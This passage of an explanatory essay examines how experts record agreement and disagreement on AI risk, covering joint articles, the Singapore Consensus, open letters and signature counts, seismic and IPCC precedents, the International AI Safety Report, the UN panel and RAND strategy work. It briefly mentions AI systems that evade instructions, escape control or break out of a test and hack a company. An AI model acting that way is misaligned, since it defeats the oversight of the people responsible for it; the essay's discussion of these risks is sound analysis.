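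Five of the points (1, 3, 4, 6 and 7) mainly concern current systems or the years before either side thinks strong AGI likely. Points 2 and 11 are conditional. Someone who gives strong AGI within a decade a 60 percent chance and someone who gives it 1 percent can both accept point 2 without changing their forecasts. Point 2 is also close to true by definition, since a machine that adapts as well as top humans could take over new tasks as fast as people moved to them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede little by accepting it, because they think strong AGI won't come out of a laboratory and that if it did arrive within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

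Point 4 did depend on a change of forecast, because it includes the statement that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo could not have agreed to that when *AI 2027* came out, since his median date was 2028. By the time of the joint article, his median was 2030, Lifland's had moved from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's had moved from 2031 to 2033. They attribute the changes to events and to a better forecasting model. Even then, they agreed "only barely".

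The policy points, 8 and 9, are the best examples of what Sunstein had in mind. Both sides want developers to explain publicly why they believe their systems are safe, and both want legal protection for whistleblowers. One side wants early warning of an intelligence explosion, while the other doubts there will be one but thinks openness about AI development is useful anyway. A legislator could start drafting from these points without deciding which side is right.

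The five authors did not give a probability of catastrophe or say whether anyone should slow AI development. They also did not resolve any of their main disagreements. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side had disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that the speed of AI progress is strictly limited, that control without alignment is enough, and that policymakers can give "speculative" risks a low priority. The joint article records some of these differences as reservations.

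If both sides expect much the same events until 2029, those events can't do much to show which side is right. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk had a similar problem, since its participants disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. One reader of the Asterisk article asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The authors had no list, but said they were working together on measures that would distinguish the two futures early.

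Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a middle ground between the two worldviews is hard to find. They think each worldview's assumptions, vocabulary and way of reading evidence support one another, so people can't just take half of each.

In the dispute over medicine, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases, to show how slowly AI spreads where mistakes have serious consequences. AI Futures Project replied with a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argued that the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI is adopted. These facts don't contradict each other, but readers who think institutions decide how fast a technology spreads will give more weight to the hospital tool than readers who think individuals do.

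The joint article is compatible with this argument because its five authors kept their own positions and listed the claims that follow from both worldviews, rather than settling on a middle position. A middle position on timing might put strong AGI in about 2050, which none of them proposed. The list will probably shrink as AI improves, because several of its claims apply only until strong AGI arrives. It also doesn't help anyone choose between two items on it. Both sides would fund alignment research and other means of control, but a funder who can afford only one would have to judge which worldview is correct.

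### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers can also write a joint text about what to study. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and people from several government safety institutes. They all took part as individuals, so the result did not bind their employers.

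An eight-member planning committee wrote the first draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) by combining proposals from the International AI Safety Report, an official review of the evidence, with about a dozen existing research agendas. It sent the draft to all the participants and revised it several times after written comments and discussion in person. The final text is meant to contain "points of broad consensus", but the paper's account of the process mentions no vote or other consensus rule. Readers can't tell how many participants objected to a given item, or whether the committee dropped items that some of them wanted.

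Two choices made agreement easier. The committee limited the text to technical research, which excluded AI policy questions such as whether to halt development. It also included a glossary of disputed words, such as "alignment" and "intelligence", without claiming that its definitions were better than anyone else's, so participants could dislike a definition and still accept the sentences that used it.

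The most useful idea in the document is the "area of mutual interest", research or information that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. Song and colleagues compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards, because a crash hurts both companies and a safety technique gives neither much of an advantage. For AI, their examples include risk thresholds, ways to verify claims about systems, and standards for managing risk. A Chinese laboratory and an American one could agree to share a test for whether a model helps people attack computer networks, even if they disagree completely about extinction.

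The comparison has limits, because some safety knowledge is also commercially valuable. A method that makes an AI agent more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and an evaluation of dangerous abilities may reveal how to produce them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is more careful, describing research on managing risk as "often" an area of mutual interest, at least where it does not involve sensitive intellectual property.

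It is also easier to agree that research is valuable than on which research should come first. Drafters can satisfy someone who wants another topic by adding it. The original text covers three broad areas (assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release), each with many topics. Someone who thinks AI will escape human control and someone who worries about faulty chatbots can both find their subject there. Their agreement would be tested only if they had to divide a budget.

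More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, which is longer and somewhat closer to policy. Growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough, so the drafters added society's ability to withstand failures as a fourth area. They also added ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs. They still call the main text "not a policy document". Yet Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They also acknowledge that developers need stronger incentives to use these methods, but a consensus limited to research can't provide those incentives.

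### How much a signature commits someone to

Open letters are much shorter, so a single word can determine who signs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the pause letter of March 2023 and the superintelligence statement of October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published the extinction statement of May 2023. Employees of AI companies released "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026.

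| Statement | What signers request | What they need to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, starting now | Development is already moving too fast |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as with pandemics and nuclear war | The risk is serious enough for that comparison |
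| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody should build it under present conditions |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | The world may need such tools |

A text can make a strong claim about risk without asking its signers to do much. The extinction statement described the danger in alarming terms but proposed no particular remedy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though they had not signed the pause letter, which would have required them to stop some of their own work. "Pacing the Frontier" described the danger more mildly than the extinction statement and made a more specific request, but the request does not change the current speed of development.

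Statements on other AI risks can be just as brief. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates signed one urging governments and businesses to prepare for economic upheaval, according to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026). A person could sign it without expecting AI to escape human control.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi explains how the wording of the employees' letter widened its support. The drafters asked for preparation rather than action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "slowdown", and did not mention extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

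Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI is very likely to kill everyone, welcomed the letter but called it soft. Among other complaints, he argued that the phrase "emerging risks" is ambiguous, because readers may take it to mean models that break out of a test and hack a company, while some signers mean machines that replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Zvi agreed with that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have kept many people from signing, and defended the ambiguity as deliberate.

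Both have a point. The phrase works much like Kent's "serious possibility", which his colleagues approved while thinking of quite different odds. But vagueness about the danger does less harm here, because a government can begin the requested work on ways to verify a slowdown without knowing which danger each signer fears. The letter also doesn't describe the tools, which matters more. One signer from Meta wrote that people would need "much more clarity" about what pacing means.

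The signers' comments show how much they disagreed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes the list of signers, copied on the day of publication, and 70 public comments. An Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. An OpenAI employee feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. A Google researcher warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a sudden one in a crisis. They could all support building the tools, but would probably disagree as soon as someone proposed using them.

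### What a count of signatures measures

A signature count includes only people who agreed with a text, heard about it and were willing to sign, so a group with less support for the text can produce more signatures. Suppose two companies have 1,000 employees each. At one, 800 agree with a letter and 5 percent of them sign, which makes 40 signatures. At the other, 200 agree and half of them sign, which makes 100.

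Zvi reproduces a calculation for "Pacing the Frontier" from the evening it came out, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Staff | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

The number of signatures doesn't show what share of the staff agree with the letter. Those who didn't sign include opponents, people with no opinion, people worried about their jobs and people who hadn't read the letter yet, so the true share could be anywhere from about 4 percent to nearly all. A critic could still say that 96 percent of the staff declined to sign, and a supporter could say that more than a thousand insiders had raised the alarm.

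The differences between the companies are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, which may have made signing feel safer there. The figure for Google DeepMind may mix two groups, because the signers listed under Google include people from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud, while the staff number appears to cover only DeepMind. Zvi also thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, which would make the list more impressive but less representative.

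The number of signers rose within days, possibly without anyone changing their mind. akrolsmir counted 1,134 on 28 July, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 a few days later. Of the first 1,134, 267 (nearly a quarter) signed anonymously, and others with the same view may have decided that even an anonymous signature was too risky. The totals for the pause letter and the superintelligence statement also mix experts with the general public, because anyone could sign them.

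Signatures are useful in a way that a survey isn't, because they show publicly who holds a view. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. An engineer who privately favours a slowdown may assume that her colleagues and competitors don't. She can learn otherwise from a public list, and the signers know that others have seen their names. That could make cooperation easier even if the signers are a small minority, particularly when they include chief scientists.

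To find out what share of employees agree with the text, someone would have to survey a random sample of staff in private, with "yes", "no" and "don't know" as the possible answers. A second question could be whether companies should slow down now. The difference in agreement between the two questions would show how much of the support for the text depends on its being limited to preparation.

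## How official assessments record disagreement: earthquakes, climate and AI

People drafting an open letter can leave out any sentence that would deter others from signing. A panel that reports to governments is less free to leave out disputed questions, because they are often the ones governments need answered. Earthquake and climate scientists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and they handled it in different ways.

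### Two studies of the same power plants

In the 1980s, US authorities wanted to know how likely strong shaking was at the nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Large earthquakes are so uncommon there that scientists had little data and did not understand well what causes them. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, set out the standard calculation, which starts from the areas and faults where earthquakes could begin, called sources. For a given strength of shaking,

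annual rate at the site = the sum over all sources of (earthquakes per year) × (share of them that shake the site at least that hard)

Suppose a nearby source produces an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every 50 years on average, and one in 200 of these would shake the plant hard enough to matter. The nearby source then causes such shaking at a rate of 0.02 × 0.005, or 0.0001 times a year. A more distant source produces an earthquake of that size every 10 years, and one in 2,000 would shake the plant that hard, which adds 0.00005. The total is 0.00015 times a year, or about once in 6,700 years. The chance of such shaking at least once in t years is 1 − e^(−0.00015t), which is about 0.6 percent for a plant that runs for 40 years.

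Experts can disagree about every input to an earthquake hazard assessment, including where a source ends, how often it produces earthquakes, how large they could be and how quickly the shaking fades with distance.

Two teams made these judgments separately and published their results in 1989. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covered all 69 sites with operating plants. It questioned many experts individually about both the sources and the shaking. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of the same sites. It grouped geoscientists into teams to judge the sources, while its own analysts estimated the shaking from a weighted combination of models.

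For most sites, the two studies' mean hazard estimates differed significantly, but their medians were much closer. A few extreme answers can cause this, because they pull the mean much further than the median.

The gap caused what Budnitz and colleagues call "considerable consternation", because the results had important implications for policy. Several years of comparisons and new studies never fully explained the gap.

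### Separating the advocate from the judge

In 1993 the US Department of Energy, EPRI and the regulator set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose seven members wrote the 1997 report. They deliberated for four years, according to *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009).

The abstract of the committee's report attributes differences between such studies to procedure rather than to technical matters. The main text supports a weaker claim, because there the committee blames both the inputs and the procedures for the gap between the two 1980s studies and says it chose not to investigate which errors either team had made. Its emphasis on procedure therefore rests on the judgment of its seven experienced members, not on a test.

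The committee thought that confusion about experts' roles often caused trouble, so it defined three separate ones. A proponent argues for a particular technical position. An evaluator assesses all the positions in the field, including her own. An integrator combines these assessments to describe what the field as a whole knows. One person can play several roles during a project, as long as everyone knows which one she is playing. Otherwise the organisers may average one expert's favourite model with another expert's summary of the whole literature, as though both had answered the same question.

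The committee also gave up on getting experts to agree on one correct interpretation, because it considered such agreement unlikely for complex questions about the earth. It wanted a study to represent the range of interpretations that the evidence can support, and how much credibility each deserves. Experts can agree on that description even if each prefers a different interpretation.

Vera and Tom could do the same for AI risk. Vera would first make her case for 20 percent and Tom his for 1 percent. Each would then evaluate the evidence for both positions and propose how a fair summary of the field would weight them. They might both accept a summary that gives 70 percent of the weight to estimates below 5 percent and 30 percent to higher ones, without changing their own forecasts. A minister would learn more from that summary than from a sentence they could both sign because they interpreted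 it differently.

The committee defined four levels of study, with experts more closely involved at each higher level. An integrator with little money can work from the literature and her own judgment. At level 4, a facilitator assembles a panel, organises the exchange between its members and combines their assessments. Budnitz and colleagues thought most questions did not need a panel, and mentioned budgets of a million dollars or more for the most important projects. For complex questions, they wanted outside reviewers to follow the work as it happened, because procedural mistakes can be hard to find afterwards.

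A level 4 facilitator normally gives the experts equal weight but may weight them unequally if equal weights would misrepresent the field. The sponsors wanted that option because a single outlier can determine the final estimate under strict equal weighting. The facilitator relies on judgment of what the wider field thinks, whereas Cooke's model sets weights by performance on test questions. The facilitator's approach would be harder to use fairly on AI risk, because anyone who called an estimate of 20 percent or 0.1 percent an outlier would first have to decide whether the field consists of safety researchers, machine-learning engineers, forecasters or all of them.

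The committee considered its method successful if separate groups using it got results that overlapped within their uncertainty bands. Groups with very wide bands could meet this criterion easily, and meeting it would not show that their estimates were accurate, since checking them would take 6,700 years. But a regulator still benefits if the answer doesn't depend on which team it hires. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the method, and *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, by Ake, Munson and colleagues, later revised the guidance.

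### The ice sheet missing from the summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. In the summary for policymakers of its 2007 report, it projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range came from models of water expanding as it warms, glaciers melting outside the polar regions, and ice sheets responding slowly. It left out the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica would flow into the sea much faster. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres.

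Scientists had recently seen how quickly polar ice can change. In early 2002, a large section of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within five weeks. The glaciers behind it then sped up, apparently because the shelf no longer held them back. The ice-sheet models included neither process.

In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from more extreme ones. In passages reprinted by Grist, they compare the IPCC's 2007 summary with the previous one. The 2007 summary gave a narrower range for sea-level rise this century, with a lower upper end. For later centuries, the earlier summary had given a figure for West Antarctica, but the 2007 summary did not mention the ice sheet. Readers of the new summary would have thought the IPCC had become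 more certain about sea-level rise, when it had actually become less certain about the ice.

The IPCC discussed the limits of its models elsewhere in the report. But a climate scientist interviewed by IEEE Spectrum complained that reporters and officials treat the published range as complete.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why the IPCC gave no projection for West Antarctica. The writing groups had become less certain partly because of new evidence, and partly because of how the IPCC selected their members and how those members worked together. A different procedure might therefore have led to a different summary of the same research.

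Oppenheimer and colleagues had pointed out that the IPCC could have used expert elicitation where the models fell short. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer, Cooke and two others published such a study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. They asked 22 ice-sheet experts for probability distributions and combined them using Cooke's performance weights. The table shows the estimates of how much the ice sheets alone would add to sea level by 2100.

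| Warming | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

With 5°C of warming, the 95th percentile for total sea level rise, including glaciers and the expansion of water, was above two metres, more than three times the upper end of the 2007 range. The experts were still judging a process that nobody could model well, and a high score on Cooke's test questions does not guarantee good judgment about an ice sheet's collapse. But for engineers designing a sea wall, an estimated 5 percent chance of more than two metres is much more useful than a warning that the models are incomplete.

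In 2021 the IPCC published a main range for sea-level rise and added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It labelled the second statement "low confidence".

### The case for reporting what the panel agrees on

*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to the journal *Science*, accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of making several misleading statements in their criticism of the 2007 report, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The 2007 summary did acknowledge that the ice sheets might contribute more to sea level rise, and explained that scientists knew too little to give an upper bound, which is a reasonable ground for not publishing one.

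Oppenheimer and colleagues concede that the full chapters described the models' limitations. They object that these caveats became cryptic or disappeared in the summary, and that policymakers then anchored on the figures that remained. The dispute is therefore partly about what people will remember from a range and a warning printed beside it. The 2021 report addresses this well by giving a separate figure for the extreme case.

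Consensus also gives a report political weight. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains that governments edit the IPCC's summary line by line, while scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute in later negotiations. The IPCC's first report helped start negotiations for the UN climate convention, and its second contributed to the Kyoto Protocol. If the IPCC had published only individual estimates, any government reluctant to act could have picked the estimate it preferred.

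Oppenheimer and colleagues don't deny this. They thought that governments had needed consensus to establish the basic science, but that by 2007 a full account of the uncertainty mattered more. By that reasoning, AI might still be at the stage where agreed findings are most useful, since governments have had only a few years of official reports on it. But the possibility of catastrophe is central to the argument about AI, and Bommasani points out that AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks, which a consensus process may play down.

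### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a shared review of the evidence on the most advanced AI systems. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

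The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a statement of principles and procedures, sets out the rules for the first report. Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The Chair chooses the writers and makes the final decision on scope, content and wording. If the panel can't reach consensus on a passage, the Chair decides, and a member who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

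The 2025 edition had 96 contributing experts, according to Bommasani. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), the second edition, reports more than 100. The advisory panel, with nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, gave only technical feedback. The experts, led by Bengio, had "full discretion" over the content.

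Governments therefore have much less control over this text than over the IPCC's summary. No government can delete an awkward finding, and diplomats don't have to approve each line. But a government that never approved the text can easily ignore it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, the individual contributors or the governments that supported it. Miller's warning about official group positions applies here too, since a contributor's name on the report doesn't show that she believes every sentence.

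Because one person has the last word, his own views also matter. Bengio has publicly warned that AI might cause catastrophic harm, so sceptics could suspect the report of leaning that way. The range of contributors offers some protection, since the 2025 edition lists both Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies, and much more worried researchers such as Stuart Russell.

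The rules prohibit the report from making policy recommendations. This makes agreement easier, because an expert who opposes a moratorium can accept a finding that some models evade their instructions, and doing so won't look like support for a moratorium. The report still isn't entirely neutral, since its writers choose which risks to cover and at what length.

The rules also require the report to state where experts agree, and where and why they don't. The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities to pose a risk of loss of control, but widely varying views about the next several years. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

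That passage avoids the problem with the 2007 sea-level range because it keeps the extreme possibility in the text. But it gives only the range of views, which is half of what the seismic committee asked for. It doesn't indicate how much support each view has among experts or how well the evidence supports it. "Some experts" could mean 5 percent of them or half, and a minister deciding how much to spend on the danger would want to know which. The writers could add survey results, as long as they printed the exact question, or ask the contributors for private estimates and publish the distribution.

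Another passage, which Bommasani quotes, reports a "high-level consensus" on method: experts should judge the openness of AI models by marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do without it. Experts still disagree about how large that danger is, but with a shared measure they can at least look for the same evidence.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and serve in a personal capacity. Their terms last three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

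The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. In it, the panel (2026) describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement, in a way that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. The table compares the panel's rules with those of the other assessments.

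| Assessment | Who has the last word on the text | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic study, level 4 | The facilitator, who aims for a result the panel can endorse | The result shows the range of views and their weights |
| IPCC summary | Governments edit each line, but scientists can veto changes | Standard terms express uncertainty, and the full report can include other interpretations |
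| International AI Safety Report | The Chair | The text describes it, and advisers can add a dissenting note |
| UN panel | The panel | Members need not endorse every point |

Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The disclaimer in the panel's report also refers to "a broad consensus among its members" but doesn't define it, so readers can't tell whether 39 members supported a finding or 25.

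Although the mandate includes disagreement, the executive summary doesn't describe any dispute between experts and instead words catastrophic risk carefully. According to the summary, the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Tom, who puts the risk at 1 percent, and Vera, who puts it at 20 percent, could both accept all of this, because the lack of a guarantee is compatible with almost any probability. The summary does at least mention the danger, which the IPCC's 2007 summary didn't do for West Antarctica. But a government can't learn from these sentences how likely the panel thinks a catastrophe is, or how far its members differ.

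The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Waiting for consensus makes this worse, since experts usually take time to agree on what new evidence means. The panel's plan to publish short briefs on fast-moving subjects between its annual reports is a partial remedy. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested similar special reports on climate in 2007, possibly written by small, competing teams. The panel could also use competing teams, which would let governments see whether two groups reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

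Governments currently can't get an independent check by comparing the UN report with the International AI Safety Report. Besides Bengio, at least four members of the UN panel contributed to the 2025 safety report. The two reports also draw on much of the same research, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. The Singapore Consensus also used the safety report as a starting point.

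The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on its *Preliminary Report* page that its next annual report will inform a second meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

### Could a conference form a consensus?

Rishi Bommasani distinguishes between summarising the evidence and forming a consensus about it. In his view, the International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence very well and should keep doing so, including by noting where experts already agree. He found no established process for getting AI researchers to work through their disagreements on policy questions, and proposed that NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference, take on that role. He wrote this before the UN panel existed.

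NeurIPS has the advantage of size, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. Bommasani thinks a consensus formed there would seem legitimate to researchers and credible to governments. He considers the international AI summits too political for forming one. At the 2023 summit, the American vice president spoke of addressing the full spectrum of AI risk, while her successor told the 2025 summit he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

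He suggests starting with cheap trials. NeurIPS could set up a working group that meets throughout the year, or invite papers that analyse conflicting evidence. It could also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the conference. If the organisers surveyed the same people privately both times, they could see who had changed their mind, which most of the official assessments can't show.

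Bommasani's two example topics are narrow. The first is which tests of AI systems are valid enough for regulators to rely on. EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but researchers haven't agreed on which ones qualify. The second is how a law should decide which models it covers. The Biden administration used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Some researchers support such thresholds, some consider them a poor indicator of risk, and some would combine them with other measures. People who disagree about extinction could still make progress on both topics, and regulators could use the answers.

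Bommasani expects critics to object that AI researchers are too divided. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and reached consensus through the IPCC only after sustained effort. But they also had a growing body of measurements, and the history of ozone research suggests how much measurements can matter. Oppenheimer and colleagues recall that from 1974 onward, scientists projected ozone loss with models that left out the reactions responsible for most of it. Some researchers worried about the omission, but official assessments generally played it down until scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. AI researchers may get comparable evidence about which tests predict real failures, but such evidence about extinction would come too late to use.

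Industry influence may be a bigger obstacle. Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies provide much of NeurIPS's funding and employ many of its attendees. He thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That works when one reviewer has a tie to one paper, but a threshold for regulation would affect the employers of a large share of the people discussing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before the UN panel existed, proposes a stricter rule. Only people with no direct ties to industry or government would sit on the panel's expert committee, and companies would have an advisory role. NeurIPS could adopt the same rule for its working group, but it would then lose the votes of many people who know the newest systems best.

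## Deciding policy while experts disagree

A panel that reports to governments can leave a disputed question open, but a government can't put off its decision in the same way, because companies keep building AI systems while it waits for experts to agree. The government has to work out which of its decisions depend on the dispute.

### RAND's search for a shared goal

One proposal is to argue about a goal that both sides share instead of the size of the risk. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that the debate is polarised and produces too few concrete strategies. Yuan (2026), in a summary for Chinese readers with the same title, describes one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that sees AI as an existential threat.

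Predd and colleagues argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. The first is a way for people to coexist with AI systems while keeping "meaningful agency". The second is a global security architecture that keeps competing countries stable enough to build the first. Each depends on the other. For example, a country that fears a surprise attack may hand military decisions to AI because its generals decide too slowly.

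Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author, defines agency in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) as the capacity to set and pursue all our other values. He thinks people could lose it gradually, and even experience the loss as a convenience, until AI has shaped every option they choose from. According to Yuan, the paper finds that the United States and China share an interest in preventing this loss, since both want to keep their capacity for self-determination.

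The argument for a new goal is that popular strategies solve one problem by making another worse. Jim Mitre writes in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a crash programme to build AGI might keep the United States ahead, but could also provoke China into a race. A moratorium would deal with the danger of an AI escaping control, but another country might use the pause to pull ahead. Chessen finds in *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) that seven such strategies all rely on unresolved assumptions, and warns that committing too early or too late closes off options.

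The research on expert disagreement suggests this would help with some disputes more than others. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, most people on both sides expected AI to eventually replace humans as the main force shaping the future, so both had a reason to care about agency. But the sceptics expected this to happen about four centuries later than the concerned group did. The two groups could therefore share RAND's goal but disagree about how much to spend on it this decade.

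The goal also leaves the causal disputes open. Experts on the 2026 forecasting panel disagreed about whether governments would act after smaller disasters, and anyone designing a security architecture has to make an assumption about that. Not everyone sees the need for such an architecture, either. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* explains that RAND's researchers accept AGI as a technically credible possibility. Someone who expects AI to spread like electricity, however, may think existing institutions are enough.

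"Meaningful agency" could also turn out to be as empty as "responsible development". Vera might say that a company has given up its agency once AI runs its research, while Tom might compare that to using an autopilot. A narrower rule would serve them better, such as requiring every hospital to be able to work for a week without its AI systems.

A rule like that is an example of resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy because experts differ so much about what is coming. Resilience is useful against many kinds of harm, but less so against an existential catastrophe, which by definition leaves no recovery.

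### Are the estimates good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep estimates of existential risk out of policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government may restrict people's freedom only for reasons it can explain to them, and that nobody can give such reasons for a figure like 10 percent.

They consider three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but extinction from AI has no close precedent. She can also calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physics gives the energy needed for a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. Or she can rely on her own judgment, but forecasters' judgments vary enormously. In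 the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the 75th percentile put the risk of extinction at 12 percent, at least a hundred times the estimate of a superforecaster at the 25th percentile.

Data on existing harms don't settle how large the risk is. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend in deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems rather than the ones people fear.

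A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, because scoring rules barely penalize overestimates of tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95 percent chance of having the better logarithmic score.

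That number is so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question were about an event with less than a 1 percent chance of happening. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, though few people would answer 1,000 questions about rare disasters.

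Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that policymakers read the numbers as forecasters intend. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They would reserve that label for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower.

In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they consider likely to increase existential risk.

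A commenter on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. This is a good objection to the claim about restrictions, but Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, independently of that claim, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. Someone as worried as Vera could put it on the developers instead, because they expose everyone else to a danger without asking. Better forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement, since it is about who may impose a risk on whom.

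Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that they let people track who has forecast AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenario planning. Her first point is strongest for forecasts that can be checked within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting milestones on that timescale, but they disagree with her more about extinction forecasts.

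Another commenter asked which probability a policymaker should use. Companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so there is no clear "risk without safety work" to compare with. A policymaker needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk.

### When the choice depends on who is right

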